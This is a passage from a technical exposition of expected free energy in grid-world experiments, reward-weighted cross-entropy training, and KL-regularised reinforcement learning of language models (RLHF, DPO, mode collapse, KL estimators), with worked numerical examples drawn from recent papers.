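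The choice of terms has also changed. Nuijten and Lukashchuk's 2025 version adds only H(o|s,θ) − H(s′|s,a). In this version, the contributions of two of the epistemic priors partly cancel, which leaves a penalty for ambiguity but no reward for novelty. The 2026 experiments show that this omission can matter a lot.

### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues compared five methods in three small grid worlds, running each method for 1,000 episodes in each world. In every world, the agent doesn't know some fact about the layout.

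In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a four-by-four grid without stepping into either of two hidden holes. It always receives readings about every square, but they are less reliable for distant squares. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfect. The ice is slippery, so one move in ten goes in the wrong direction.

RockSample has three rocks at known positions, each equally likely to be good or bad. The agent gets a reward of 2 for taking a good rock, −3 for taking a bad one, and 1 for leaving the grid. It can also check a rock from a distance, which gives a single reading that is more accurate the closer the agent is.

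In Wumpus World, four pits, a monster and some gold are hidden on a five-by-five grid. The agent receives noisy signals when a danger is next to it, but they don't show the direction of the danger. A scan makes the signals less noisy for only one step.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary inference, no corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
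| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Epistemic priors without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Cross-entropy planning adds only the planning correction to ordinary inference. Risk-minimising planning also rewards entropy in the predicted states, so it comes close to the KL minimiser. The fourth method recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and omits the novelty prior.

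In Frozen Lake, an agent can learn to scan without valuing information about the holes. Scanning leads to a lasting state with clear readings, which lowers the ambiguity of every later step, so both methods that penalise ambiguity learn to scan. In RockSample, checking a rock has no lasting effect on the quality of later readings. Only the method with a novelty term checks any rocks, and it collects 98.7 per cent of the good ones. The other four methods go straight to the exit in all 1,000 episodes.

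The results for Wumpus World are harder to explain. Risk-minimising planning did much better than cross-entropy planning, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to the slight randomness of movement in that world. But in separate tests, risk-minimising planning converged from at most 40 per cent of the random starting points, so some of its behaviour may come from unfinished searches. Even the best method failed in most episodes, and because the optimum is unknown, it is unclear how much better a method could do.

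The researchers also set the penalty for looking for information. They gave a scan a prior weight, relative to a move, of 0.1 in Frozen Lake and 0.7 in Wumpus World, which adds a free-energy penalty of 2.30 nats and 0.36 nats respectively. The results therefore show that the full method seeks information at these settings, but they don't establish a single weighting of information against reward that would suit both worlds.

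### Information as a means to reward

None of the five methods is an expected utility planner that accounts for its own future learning. Such a planner treats its beliefs as part of the state. It predicts how each observation would change its beliefs, what it would then do, and how much utility would result. It needs no separate bonus for information, because information already raises expected utility when it leads to better actions. The agent that tested an unknown machine before deciding whether to keep playing it was such a planner.

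All five methods update their beliefs about the layout as real observations arrive, but the ones that Nuijten and colleagues derive from their objective hold these beliefs fixed while planning. Cross-entropy planning therefore can't represent the plan "check the rock, and take it only if the reading is good". Taking an unchecked rock has an expected reward of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so the agent leaves. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that without the novelty term a check has no value and leaving is optimal, but this is true only of an agent that ignores what it could do with the reading.

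An expected utility planner with beliefs as part of its state would check each rock before deciding whether to take it. The reading from on top of a rock is always right, so the agent can take the rock only if it is good, which is worth ½ × 2 = 1 on average. Three rocks and the exit are worth 4 in total. The full method averaged 4.01 (confidence interval 3.90 to 4.12), so it performed about as well as any agent could. The planner could reach the same average without valuing information for its own sake, and it would have enough time, because the full method needed only 8.6 of its 25 steps on average.

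Even distant checks have positive value for this planner. A reading from d squares away is correct with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/2)). After a "good" reading, taking the rock has a positive expected reward if that probability exceeds 0.6. The probability is 0.615 from the opposite corner of the grid, 4.24 squares away. It rises to 0.75 from two squares away, where a check is worth ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3) = 0.375.

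RockSample comes from research on such planners. Smith and Simmons used it in their 2004 paper *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*. A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent can't observe the full state. A planner of this type would have been a natural baseline. Exact planning over beliefs soon takes too much computation in large problems, so a bonus for information may still be useful as an approximation. The benefit would be less computation, which these experiments don't measure.

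In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024), Wei treats expected free energy as this kind of approximation. He compares an agent that minimises it with one that maximises reward over belief states, and shows that the information term can bring the first agent's behaviour closer to the second's. On this view, expected free energy is a good approximation to the extent that its information term matches the value of information for later decisions.

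The information bonus can differ greatly from the reading's value in reward, because information gain does not depend on the stakes. A perfectly accurate check of a rock gives log 2 = 0.693 nats whatever the rock is worth. If a good rock gave a reward of 0.02 and a bad one −0.03, the reading would be worth only 0.01 units of reward, but at β = 1 the bonus would be 0.693. If the rewards were 200 and −300, the reading would be worth 100, but the bonus would still be 0.693. An agent that receives the bonus but can't plan to use the reading would then refuse to give up one unit of reward for it.

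In all three grid worlds, what the agent can learn also helps it reach its goal. An agent that values information for its own sake would therefore often behave like one that values it only as a means to its goal. Adding a fourth rock that the agent can check but never take would distinguish them. Checking that rock would still provide up to 0.693 nats of information and lower the expected free energy, but the expected utility planner would have no reason to use a step on it.

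## Supervised cross-entropy training as reward maximisation

Engineers train most predictive models, including language models, by minimising the cross-entropy H(data, model). The data are fixed, so training changes only the model's probabilities. This maximises an expected utility that measures how well the model predicts the data. If the engineers also select or weight the training examples by reward, the same procedure can raise the expected reward of the model's outputs.

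### The log score

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7 and announces a probability r. The forecaster's payoff is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability announced for whatever happens. The expected payoff is

0.7 log r + 0.3 log(1 − r).

The slope of the expected payoff, 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), is positive when r is below 0.7 and negative when r is above it, so the forecaster does best by announcing 0.7. This gives an expected payoff of −0.611, compared with −0.693 for announcing 0.5 and −0.765 for announcing 0.9. Under some other payoffs, the forecaster would do better by being dishonest. For example, if the payoff were the probability announced for the outcome that occurs, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4r, and the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

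With any number of outcomes, the expected log score is −H(D,r), where D is the distribution of the data and r is the forecast. Since the forecaster can't change D, the expected score is highest when r equals D.

The log score depends on how well the forecast fits the outcome, not on how good the outcome is. Suppose a forecaster could choose between the actions "sure" and "spread" and then predict the result honestly. The expected log score would be 0 for "sure" and −0.857 for "spread". But an action that always gave the worst outcome would also score 0, because its result is just as predictable. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text can't choose its outcomes this way, because its predictions don't change the text.

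### Reward-weighted regression

Cross-entropy training can incorporate reward by weighting examples according to their reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). The method, called reward-weighted regression, follows from the variational free energy.

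Write p_θ(y) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the output y, and let every reward R(y) be zero or positive. The expected reward is J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) R(y). Now take p_θ(y)R(y) as the reference function φ. Its sum is J(θ), so the free energy of any distribution q is at least −log J(θ). Changing the signs gives

log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(y) log [p_θ(y) R(y) / q(y)],

with equality when q(y) = p_θ(y)R(y)/J(θ).

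Training alternates between two steps. The engineer first sets q to p_old(y)R(y)/J_old, using the current model, which makes the bound exact. The engineer then holds q fixed and adjusts θ to raise the bound. Only the term Σ q(y) log p_θ(y) depends on θ, so this step minimises the cross-entropy H(q,p_θ). In practice, the engineer samples outputs from the old model and trains on them with the usual cross-entropy loss, weighting each output by its reward. Because the bound equals log J at the old parameters, raising it raises log J by at least as much.

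Suppose a model produces three outputs with rewards 2, 1 and 0, each with probability 1/3. After one round, their probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the expected reward rises from 1 to 1.667. Each further round doubles the odds of the best output against the middle one, so the expected reward is 1.8 after the second round and 1.889 after the third.

The zero point of the reward matters here, although it doesn't matter for expected utility. If we add 10 to every reward, the weights become 12, 11 and 10. The first round then gives probabilities of 0.364, 0.333 and 0.303, and raises the expected reward, measured without the added 10, only to 1.061. The bound still holds, but training is much slower.

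### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

If the weights are exp(βU) and the old model is uniform, q in one round of reward-weighted regression is the target distribution P. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues train directly on a target of this kind in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016). They start from a weakness of ordinary supervised training. If the data contain one reference translation of a sentence, cross-entropy treats every other translation as equally wrong, even one that differs by a single word.

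They therefore replace the reference answer y\* with random variants of it, drawn with probability

q(y) = exp(r(y,y\*)/τ) / Z,

where the reward r(y,y\*) is higher for outputs closer to the reference. They then minimise the cross-entropy H(q,p_θ). Since q is fixed, this also minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖p_θ). As τ approaches zero, q puts all its probability on the reference answer and the method becomes ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse divergence, KL(p_θ‖q). If the model can represent q exactly, both objectives have the same optimum, p_θ = q. But the forward objective only needs samples from q, which stays the same throughout training, whereas the reverse objective needs new samples from the model as it changes.

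Norouzi and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition, using the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions as the penalty. The error rate on the test set fell from 22.2 to 19.9 per cent at τ = 0.9, the best of nine temperatures. At that temperature almost all the training answers contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 sounds. The gain in English-to-French translation was smaller, from 36.5 to 36.9 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

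Training on so many wrong answers can help because these systems search for the most probable answer under p_θ instead of sampling their final answers from it. If three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1, a perfectly trained model would give the worst answer a probability of 0.09, but a search for the most probable answer would still return the best one.

That defence fails if the references disagree. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) criticises the method's behaviour with unlimited data and proposes a variant that makes the best decisions in that limit. Suppose translation B earns 1 more than translation A when judged against 60 per cent of the references, and 2 less against the others. B's expected reward is then 0.2 lower than A's. But at τ = 0.2, averaging the targets over the references gives B a probability of 0.596, so the search returns B.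 Averaging the rewards before exponentiating them would give B only 0.269. An agent that conditions on success makes a similar mistake with lotteries, because it also averages after exponentiating.

### Forward and reverse KL with a limited model

The direction of the divergence matters most when the model can't match the target. Suppose a model names a city by choosing two words independently, and the target gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.49 each and the mixtures "New Angeles" and "Los York" 0.01 each. The model can concentrate on one city, but it can't give both cities a high probability without also producing many mixtures.

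Forward KL averages over the target, so minimising it makes this model match how often each word appears there. The model chooses "New" as the first word half the time and "York" as the second word half the time. All four names therefore have probability 0.25, and half the answers are not cities.

Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it heavily penalises mixtures, which are rare in the target. If a is the probability of "New" and also of "York", setting the slope of the divergence to zero gives

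log [a/(1 − a)] = (2a − 1) log 49.

Two equally good minima are at a = 0.976, where the model almost always answers "New York", and at a = 0.024, where it almost always answers "Los Angeles". The solution a = 0.5 is not a minimum.

| Model that minimises | New York | Los Angeles | Mixtures | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forward KL | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 1.273 |
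| Reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 2.962 | 0.669 |

The second model is much better if any real city is an acceptable answer, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of how often each city occurs, because it gives Los Angeles a probability of less than one in a thousand. Real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so they could match this target exactly, and either divergence would then lead to the same result.

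Language models trained to reason often find one successful solution and stop producing others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute this to reverse KL. They study GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. They note that GRPO without an entropy bonus corresponds to a temperature of zero, where the target contains only the highest-reward answer. But forward KL to that target would also train the model to give a single answer, so the zero temperature alone can explain the collapse.

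Their remedy adds a loss that compares the model's relative preferences among a group of sampled answers with a softmax of the answers' rewards. On a benchmark of hard optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, it raised the average quality score from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent. The added loss has a positive temperature and uses a squared difference, which they chose because the gradient of forward KL can become very large. The result is good evidence for preserving variety in training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of forward KL.

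### Fine-tuning on successful outputs

Developers often collect a language model's answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them by minimising cross-entropy. This is reward-weighted regression with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes reward-weighted fine-tuning as minimising the cross-entropy between the reward-weighted data and the model.

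Qin and Springenberg derive a bound on the expected reward itself. Let p_ref be the distribution that produced the answers before filtering, with expected reward J_ref, and let q be the distribution of the answers that remain. Applying t ≥ 1 + log t to the ratio t = p_θ(y)/p_ref(y) gives

J(θ) ≥ J_ref × (1 + Σ q(y) log [p_θ(y)/p_ref(y)]).

Fine-tuning on the filtered answers maximises the right-hand side. (The earlier bound on log J is slightly tighter, but it has the same maximum.)

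They use a choice between two levers to show where the bound is loose. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds. If the data come from someone who pulls each lever equally often, the right lever produces twice as many successes as the left. A model fine-tuned on those successes therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds with probability 5/6, although it could succeed every time.

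| Probability of right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.114 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | −∞ |

The bound is exact when the model equals the reference and loosens as the two diverge. It is useless for the best policy, which gives zero probability to the left-lever successes in the filtered data. One solution is to draw new answers from the improved model, filter them and train again. In this example, each round doubles the odds of choosing the right lever, so the success rate rises from 0.833 to 0.900 and then to 0.944.

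Qin and Springenberg instead keep the old data and weight each successful answer by how much more likely it is under a recent version of the model than under the reference. If the weights always used the current model, the gradient would equal the gradient of the expected reward, and the model would learn to pull only the right lever. But the weight for a long answer is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely as under the reference, the weight is about 13,800, and a few answers can dominate training. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit the weights, which makes training more stable but the bound looser.

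They tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 worked solutions written by another model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 56.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.7 per cent after weighted fine-tuning. Weighting also raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 60.6 to 64.1 per cent, but it made little difference on an easier mathematics test, where the scores were 94.4 and 94.8 per cent.

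The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain of ten percentage points amounts to three more correct answers. The link to the theory is also indirect, because the experimenters lacked the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions and used Qwen's own initial probabilities as the reference instead. The weights therefore measured how far Qwen had moved from its starting point rather than from the source of the data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses reward-weighted regression to analyse a related method, which weights tokens by the model's own probabilities. That method has a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning and helps with some reasoning tasks, but is unstable on others.

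### Maximising the log of the success rate

With fresh samples from the current model, training on successes is more than a way of raising a bound. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, which is the sum of p_θ(y) over the correct outputs. The gradient of log p is the gradient of this sum divided by p. Since the gradient of p_θ(y) is p_θ(y) times the gradient of log p_θ(y), the result is

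gradient of log p = average, over correct outputs, of the gradient of log p_θ(y).

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to argue that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards should maximise the average of log p over prompts, whereas standard methods maximise the average of p. The two are related by the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

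The first term, p − 1, is the expected reward apart from a constant, so expected reward is a first-order approximation of the log-likelihood. The approximation is good at p = 0.9, where the first term is −0.100 and the full series is −0.105, but poor at p = 0.01, where they are −0.99 and −4.61.

For a single prompt, maximising the success rate p also maximises log p. The two objectives differ when training must trade off several prompts, because the gradient of log p weights each prompt by 1/p. Suppose one update would raise the success rate on an easy prompt from 0.90 to 0.95, and another would raise it on a hard prompt from 0.01 to 0.02. The first update increases expected reward more (0.05 against 0.01), but the second increases the log objective more (0.693 against 0.054).

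Which update is better depends on how many answers a user can draw and check. A user who asks each question once will get more correct answers after the first update. With 100 answers to check, a user will almost certainly find a correct one for the easy prompt after either update, but the second update raises the chance of finding one for the hard prompt from 0.634 to 0.867. The series reflects this dependence on the number of answers, since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k answers are all wrong.

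The paper's method, MaxRL, samples N answers per prompt and averages the gradients of the K correct ones. Standard policy gradient methods divide the same sum by N. Dividing by K gives, on average, the gradient of the first N terms of the series, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing noise. With 16 samples and p = 0.01, the prompt's weight is 14.9, compared with 1 under expected reward and 100 under the full log objective. If all the samples fail, the prompt contributes no gradient. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood, whose gradients can also be matched on average with a finite number of samples.

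Image classification allows a direct test, because the probability of the correct label is known and cross-entropy training maximises its logarithm exactly. In a comparison on ImageNet using the same type of network, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training when given enough samples, while a standard policy gradient method made little progress from its low initial success rate.

They also trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 samples per problem and 1,000 training steps. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or outperformed GRPO. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same chance of including a correct answer. Needing fewer samples helps only if something, such as a proof checker, can reliably pick out the correct answer. The method also requires every answer to be either right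 or wrong. If answers had utilities of 2, 1 and 0, there would be no single success probability whose logarithm it could maximise.

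## KL-regularised reinforcement learning of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to make its replies more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second network, the reward model, on people's comparisons of replies, and then adjust the language model so that its replies get high scores. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, giving 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. In both cases the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

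J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − τ KL(p‖p0).

Here y is a whole reply to a given prompt, R(y) is its reward, p is the model being trained and p0 is the model before this training. This is the utility-information free energy with replies as the outcomes. Most papers on language models write β instead of τ.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this would be true even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the model had explored every possible reply. They cite work on translation, dialogue, story generation and code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied.

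### The target as a posterior

The general solution for an objective of this form gives the target distribution

p\*(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/τ) / Z.

Maximising J is variational inference because −J(p)/τ is, as before, the variational free energy for the reference function p0(y) exp(R(y)/τ). Raising J therefore lowers the free energy and brings the model closer to a Bayesian posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret the original model as the prior and exp(R/τ) as the evidence that the reward provides about each reply.

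Conditioning on success misled the agent in the earlier lottery because the posterior changed the odds of the draw as well as the agent's choice. A model writing a single reply avoids this problem. Each token it chooses is added to the text without any further randomness, so a flexible enough model can match the posterior exactly. The problem recurs when the model uses a tool or talks with a person, because it can't control their responses.

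Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, through either a common solution (probability 0.09) or a rare one (probability 0.01). Correct answers have reward 1 and all others 0.

| τ | Correct | Common solution | Rare solution |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.849 | 0.094 |
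| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

The probabilities of the two solutions stay in a 9 to 1 ratio at every τ because the solutions have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

The value of τ is hard to interpret on its own, so *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives formulas for setting it from a desired success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/τ). Going from a success rate of 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81, which requires τ = 1/log 81 = 0.228. The same τ changes the success rate by different amounts on different prompts. If the model started with a success rate of 0.001 on a harder question, this τ would raise it only to 0.075.

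According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence instead of fixing τ, and used a controller to adjust τ towards that target. The controller raised τ by 2 per cent at each step if the divergence was at least 20 per cent too high, and reduced τ if the divergence was too low. τ was then a multiplier that enforced a limit on the divergence, as in the earlier constrained problem.

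Developers can get close to the target without any training by drawing n replies from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the divergence per token between this method and the KL-constrained optimum shrinks to zero as replies get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends only on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local terms. However, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the length of the reply. Moving 0.05 nats per token away from the original model takes about 148 draws for a reply of 100 tokens and e^50 for one of 1,000.

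### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both by solving the target formula for the reward:

R(y) = τ log [p\*(y)/p0(y)] + τ log Z.

The normaliser Z is a sum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer reply A to reply B is σ(R(A) − R(B)). Substituting the formula and writing p for the model in training gives

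P(A over B) = σ(τ log [p(A)/p0(A)] − τ log [p(B)/p0(B)]).

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a probability computed by one of the two language models. An engineer can therefore fit p directly by minimising the cross-entropy on the comparisons, the same method used to fit rewards, and the fitted p is the trained policy.

For example, suppose people prefer A to B 61.1 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.45, and the original model gives the two replies equal probability. At τ = 1, the fitted model produces A and B in the ratio 0.611 to 0.389, matching people's choices. At τ = 0.1, the ratio is e^4.5, or about 90 to 1, so the model almost always chooses A over B even though people prefer it only slightly more often.

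The equivalence with the penalised objective depends on having enough comparisons. If people compare only replies A and B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the original model gives A and B probability 0.4 each and a third reply, C, probability 0.2. At τ = 0.5, a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.569, 0.231 and 0.2 fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does one with 0.071, 0.029 and 0.9, which usually gives a reply that nobody has judged.

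If everyone in the data prefers A to B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of τ. With a separately trained reward model, the target policy would still give B some probability if the model gave B a finite score. With DPO, the engineer has to keep B's probability from approaching zero in some other way, such as by stopping training early.

### Variety lost in the target

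Language models often give a narrower range of answers after reinforcement learning than before it. One can measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training on checkable rewards often raises pass@1 while pass@k for larger k falls.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the narrowing is often already present in the target, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce it. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If two replies are equally likely under the original model and have rewards of 1 and 0.99, the target gives them almost equal probability at τ = 0.5, but favours the better one by 22,026 to 1 at τ = 0.001. Second, when two replies have equal rewards, the target keeps their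 relative probabilities from the original model, so lowering τ never makes the rare one more likely relative to the common one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the target gives some probability to every reply that has some probability under the original model. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At odds of 22,026 to 1, a user who asked the question a hundred times would almost certainly never see the second reply.

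GX-Chen and colleagues explain a loss of balance between good answers, but their argument can't explain every fall in pass@k. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/τ)/Z. This factor is at least one because Z is an average of terms no larger than exp(1/τ). In the table above, the rare solution becomes ten times as likely at τ = 0.1, though it remains the minority. If the checker is right and the model reaches its target, pass@k therefore rises for every k on the prompts used in training, so a fall below the original model's pass@k must have another cause.

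GX-Chen and colleagues correct the imbalance in the target by changing the rewards. Two replies have equal probability in the target when R(y) + τ log p0(y) is the same for both. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses a good reply that is common under the original model as an anchor, and raises the rewards of rarer good replies until this sum equals the anchor's. In the example, MARA adds τ log 9 (0.22 at τ = 0.1) to the reward of the rare solution. Each solution then has a probability of almost exactly one half. They report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

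Making good replies equally likely has drawbacks. A solution with ten wordings would get ten times the probability of a solution with one, the same problem as in the commuter example with the red and blue buses. The method also makes the checker's errors more harmful. If the checker wrongly accepts a nonsensical reply that has a probability of one in a billion under the original model, the ordinary target would keep that reply 90 million times rarer than the common solution, but MARA would make the two equally likely.

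### Variety lost on the way to the target

Dymetman studies rewards of 0 and 1 as τ approaches zero. The target approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the original model with all incorrect answers removed and the probabilities of the correct ones rescaled to sum to 1. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the example, it gives the two solutions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At τ = 0 itself, the filtered model is no longer the only optimum, because every mixture of correct answers has an expected reward of 1.

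A small positive τ therefore looks like a good way to get accuracy while keeping variety. Dymetman argues that this fails when the model can't represent the target exactly. He illustrates the mechanism with five answers, of which the first three are correct:

| Distribution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
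| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Varied candidate | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.93 |
| Narrow candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The varied candidate's balance of answers is much closer to the filtered model's. But the narrow candidate's probability of being correct is 0.05 higher, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.78 nats higher. If these two are the only choices, the narrow one scores higher on the objective whenever τ is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. An engineer who lowers τ to get more correct answers would push such a limited model towards a few safe answers.

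The same behaviour of reverse KL made the earlier two-word model name only one city. Dymetman adds a small experiment with a model that generates tokens in sequence, but neither example shows how far large language models are from being able to represent their targets. The target alone does not explain the observed falls in pass@k, but his argument suggests a possible cause.

The path that training takes can also eliminate variety. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for the common solution, one for the rare solution and one for all wrong answers, and an engineer raises the expected reward by small exact gradient steps with τ = 0. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The common solution starts out nine times as probable as the rare one, so its score rises nine times as fast at first, although both have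 the same reward. By the time the model is correct 90 per cent of the time, the common solution is 73 times as probable. At 99 per cent it is 238 times as probable, and the rare solution's probability has fallen to 0.004, below its original 0.01.

The paper *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly attributes the collapse to expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. The numbers above support the practical warning, but both solutions have the same expected reward, and the form of the updates favours one of them. Updates that changed every probability in proportion to its current size and its advantage in reward would keep the ratio at 9 to 1. With a positive τ, the exact gradient would also eventually restore that ratio.

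*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes preventing this collapse by dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model gives it. If that divisor is held fixed when computing the gradient, the average gradient is Σ R(y) ∇ log p(y). Following this gradient reduces a cross-entropy whose target is proportional to the reward, so it leads the model to give the two solutions equal probability.

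### Distribution matching and its critics

Other researchers change how the model approaches its target. FlowRL, by Zhu and colleagues, learns the normaliser Z for each prompt and trains the model to match a reward-based distribution. Li and colleagues, who propose a competing method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to settling on a single type of solution. This objection matters only if the model can't match the target, because otherwise forward and reverse KL have the same minimum.

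Their own method, which matches the model to the rewards within groups of sampled answers, also raised the average quality score on optimisation problems presented as images, from 38.4 per cent under GRPO to 43.1 per cent. The gains were smaller on mathematics (2.0 points) and on tasks unlike those in training (2.3 points). The method can balance only the answers it samples, and a solution with probability 0.01 appears in only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 answers.

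The filtered model is another possible target, but it gives incorrect answers zero probability. Any ordinary language model gives them some, so the reverse KL is infinite and can't be used to approach this target. Forward KL is finite, and minimising it amounts to fine-tuning on correct answers drawn from the original model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. They keep the filtered model as the target and vary the divergence within a family called α-divergences. Dymetman notes that near the reverse-KL end of this family, the penalty for incorrect answers again dominates the penalty for an uneven balance between correct ones.

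### Gradients that do not follow the objective

The KL penalty is a sum over all possible replies, so training programs estimate it from samples. Two estimators are common. For a sampled reply y, with the ratio ρ = p0(y)/p(y), they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence because the average of ρ under p is 1. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.451 and the original model gave it with probability 0.1. K1 is then 1.506 for a correct answer and −0.494 for an incorrect one, while K3 is 0.728 and 0.145 respectively. Both estimates average 0.408 nats. K3 varies less and is never negative, so many engineers prefer it.

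A correct estimate of a quantity can still give a wrong estimate of its gradient. Changing the model changes the replies it produces, and a program that only differentiates the estimate ignores this effect. Tang and Munos (2025) describe the consequences in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. If the program puts K1 in the loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is Σ p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), which equals the gradient of Σ p(y). That sum is always 1, so the average gradient is zero and the penalty only adds noise. If the program differentiates K3, the average gradient is that of KL(p0‖p), the divergence in the opposite direction. Half the square of K1 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the right gradient on average.

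The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating the estimate. This gives the right gradient for K1. For K3, it gives the gradient of KL(p‖p0) − KL(p0‖p) when the model makes a single choice.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using each arrangement:

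| Estimator and position | Divergence that the average gradient follows | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(p‖p0), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(p‖p0) − KL(p0‖p) | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | KL(p0‖p) | Stable |

The middle column is for a single choice. The formula in its third row may explain why training collapsed. The penalty rewards a high KL(p0‖p), which grows without limit as the probability of any one of the original model's replies approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum. Shah and colleagues found that setups with the correct gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training subject.

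K3 in the loss is the arrangement that GRPO made popular. Although training was stable, it leads to a different policy. For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

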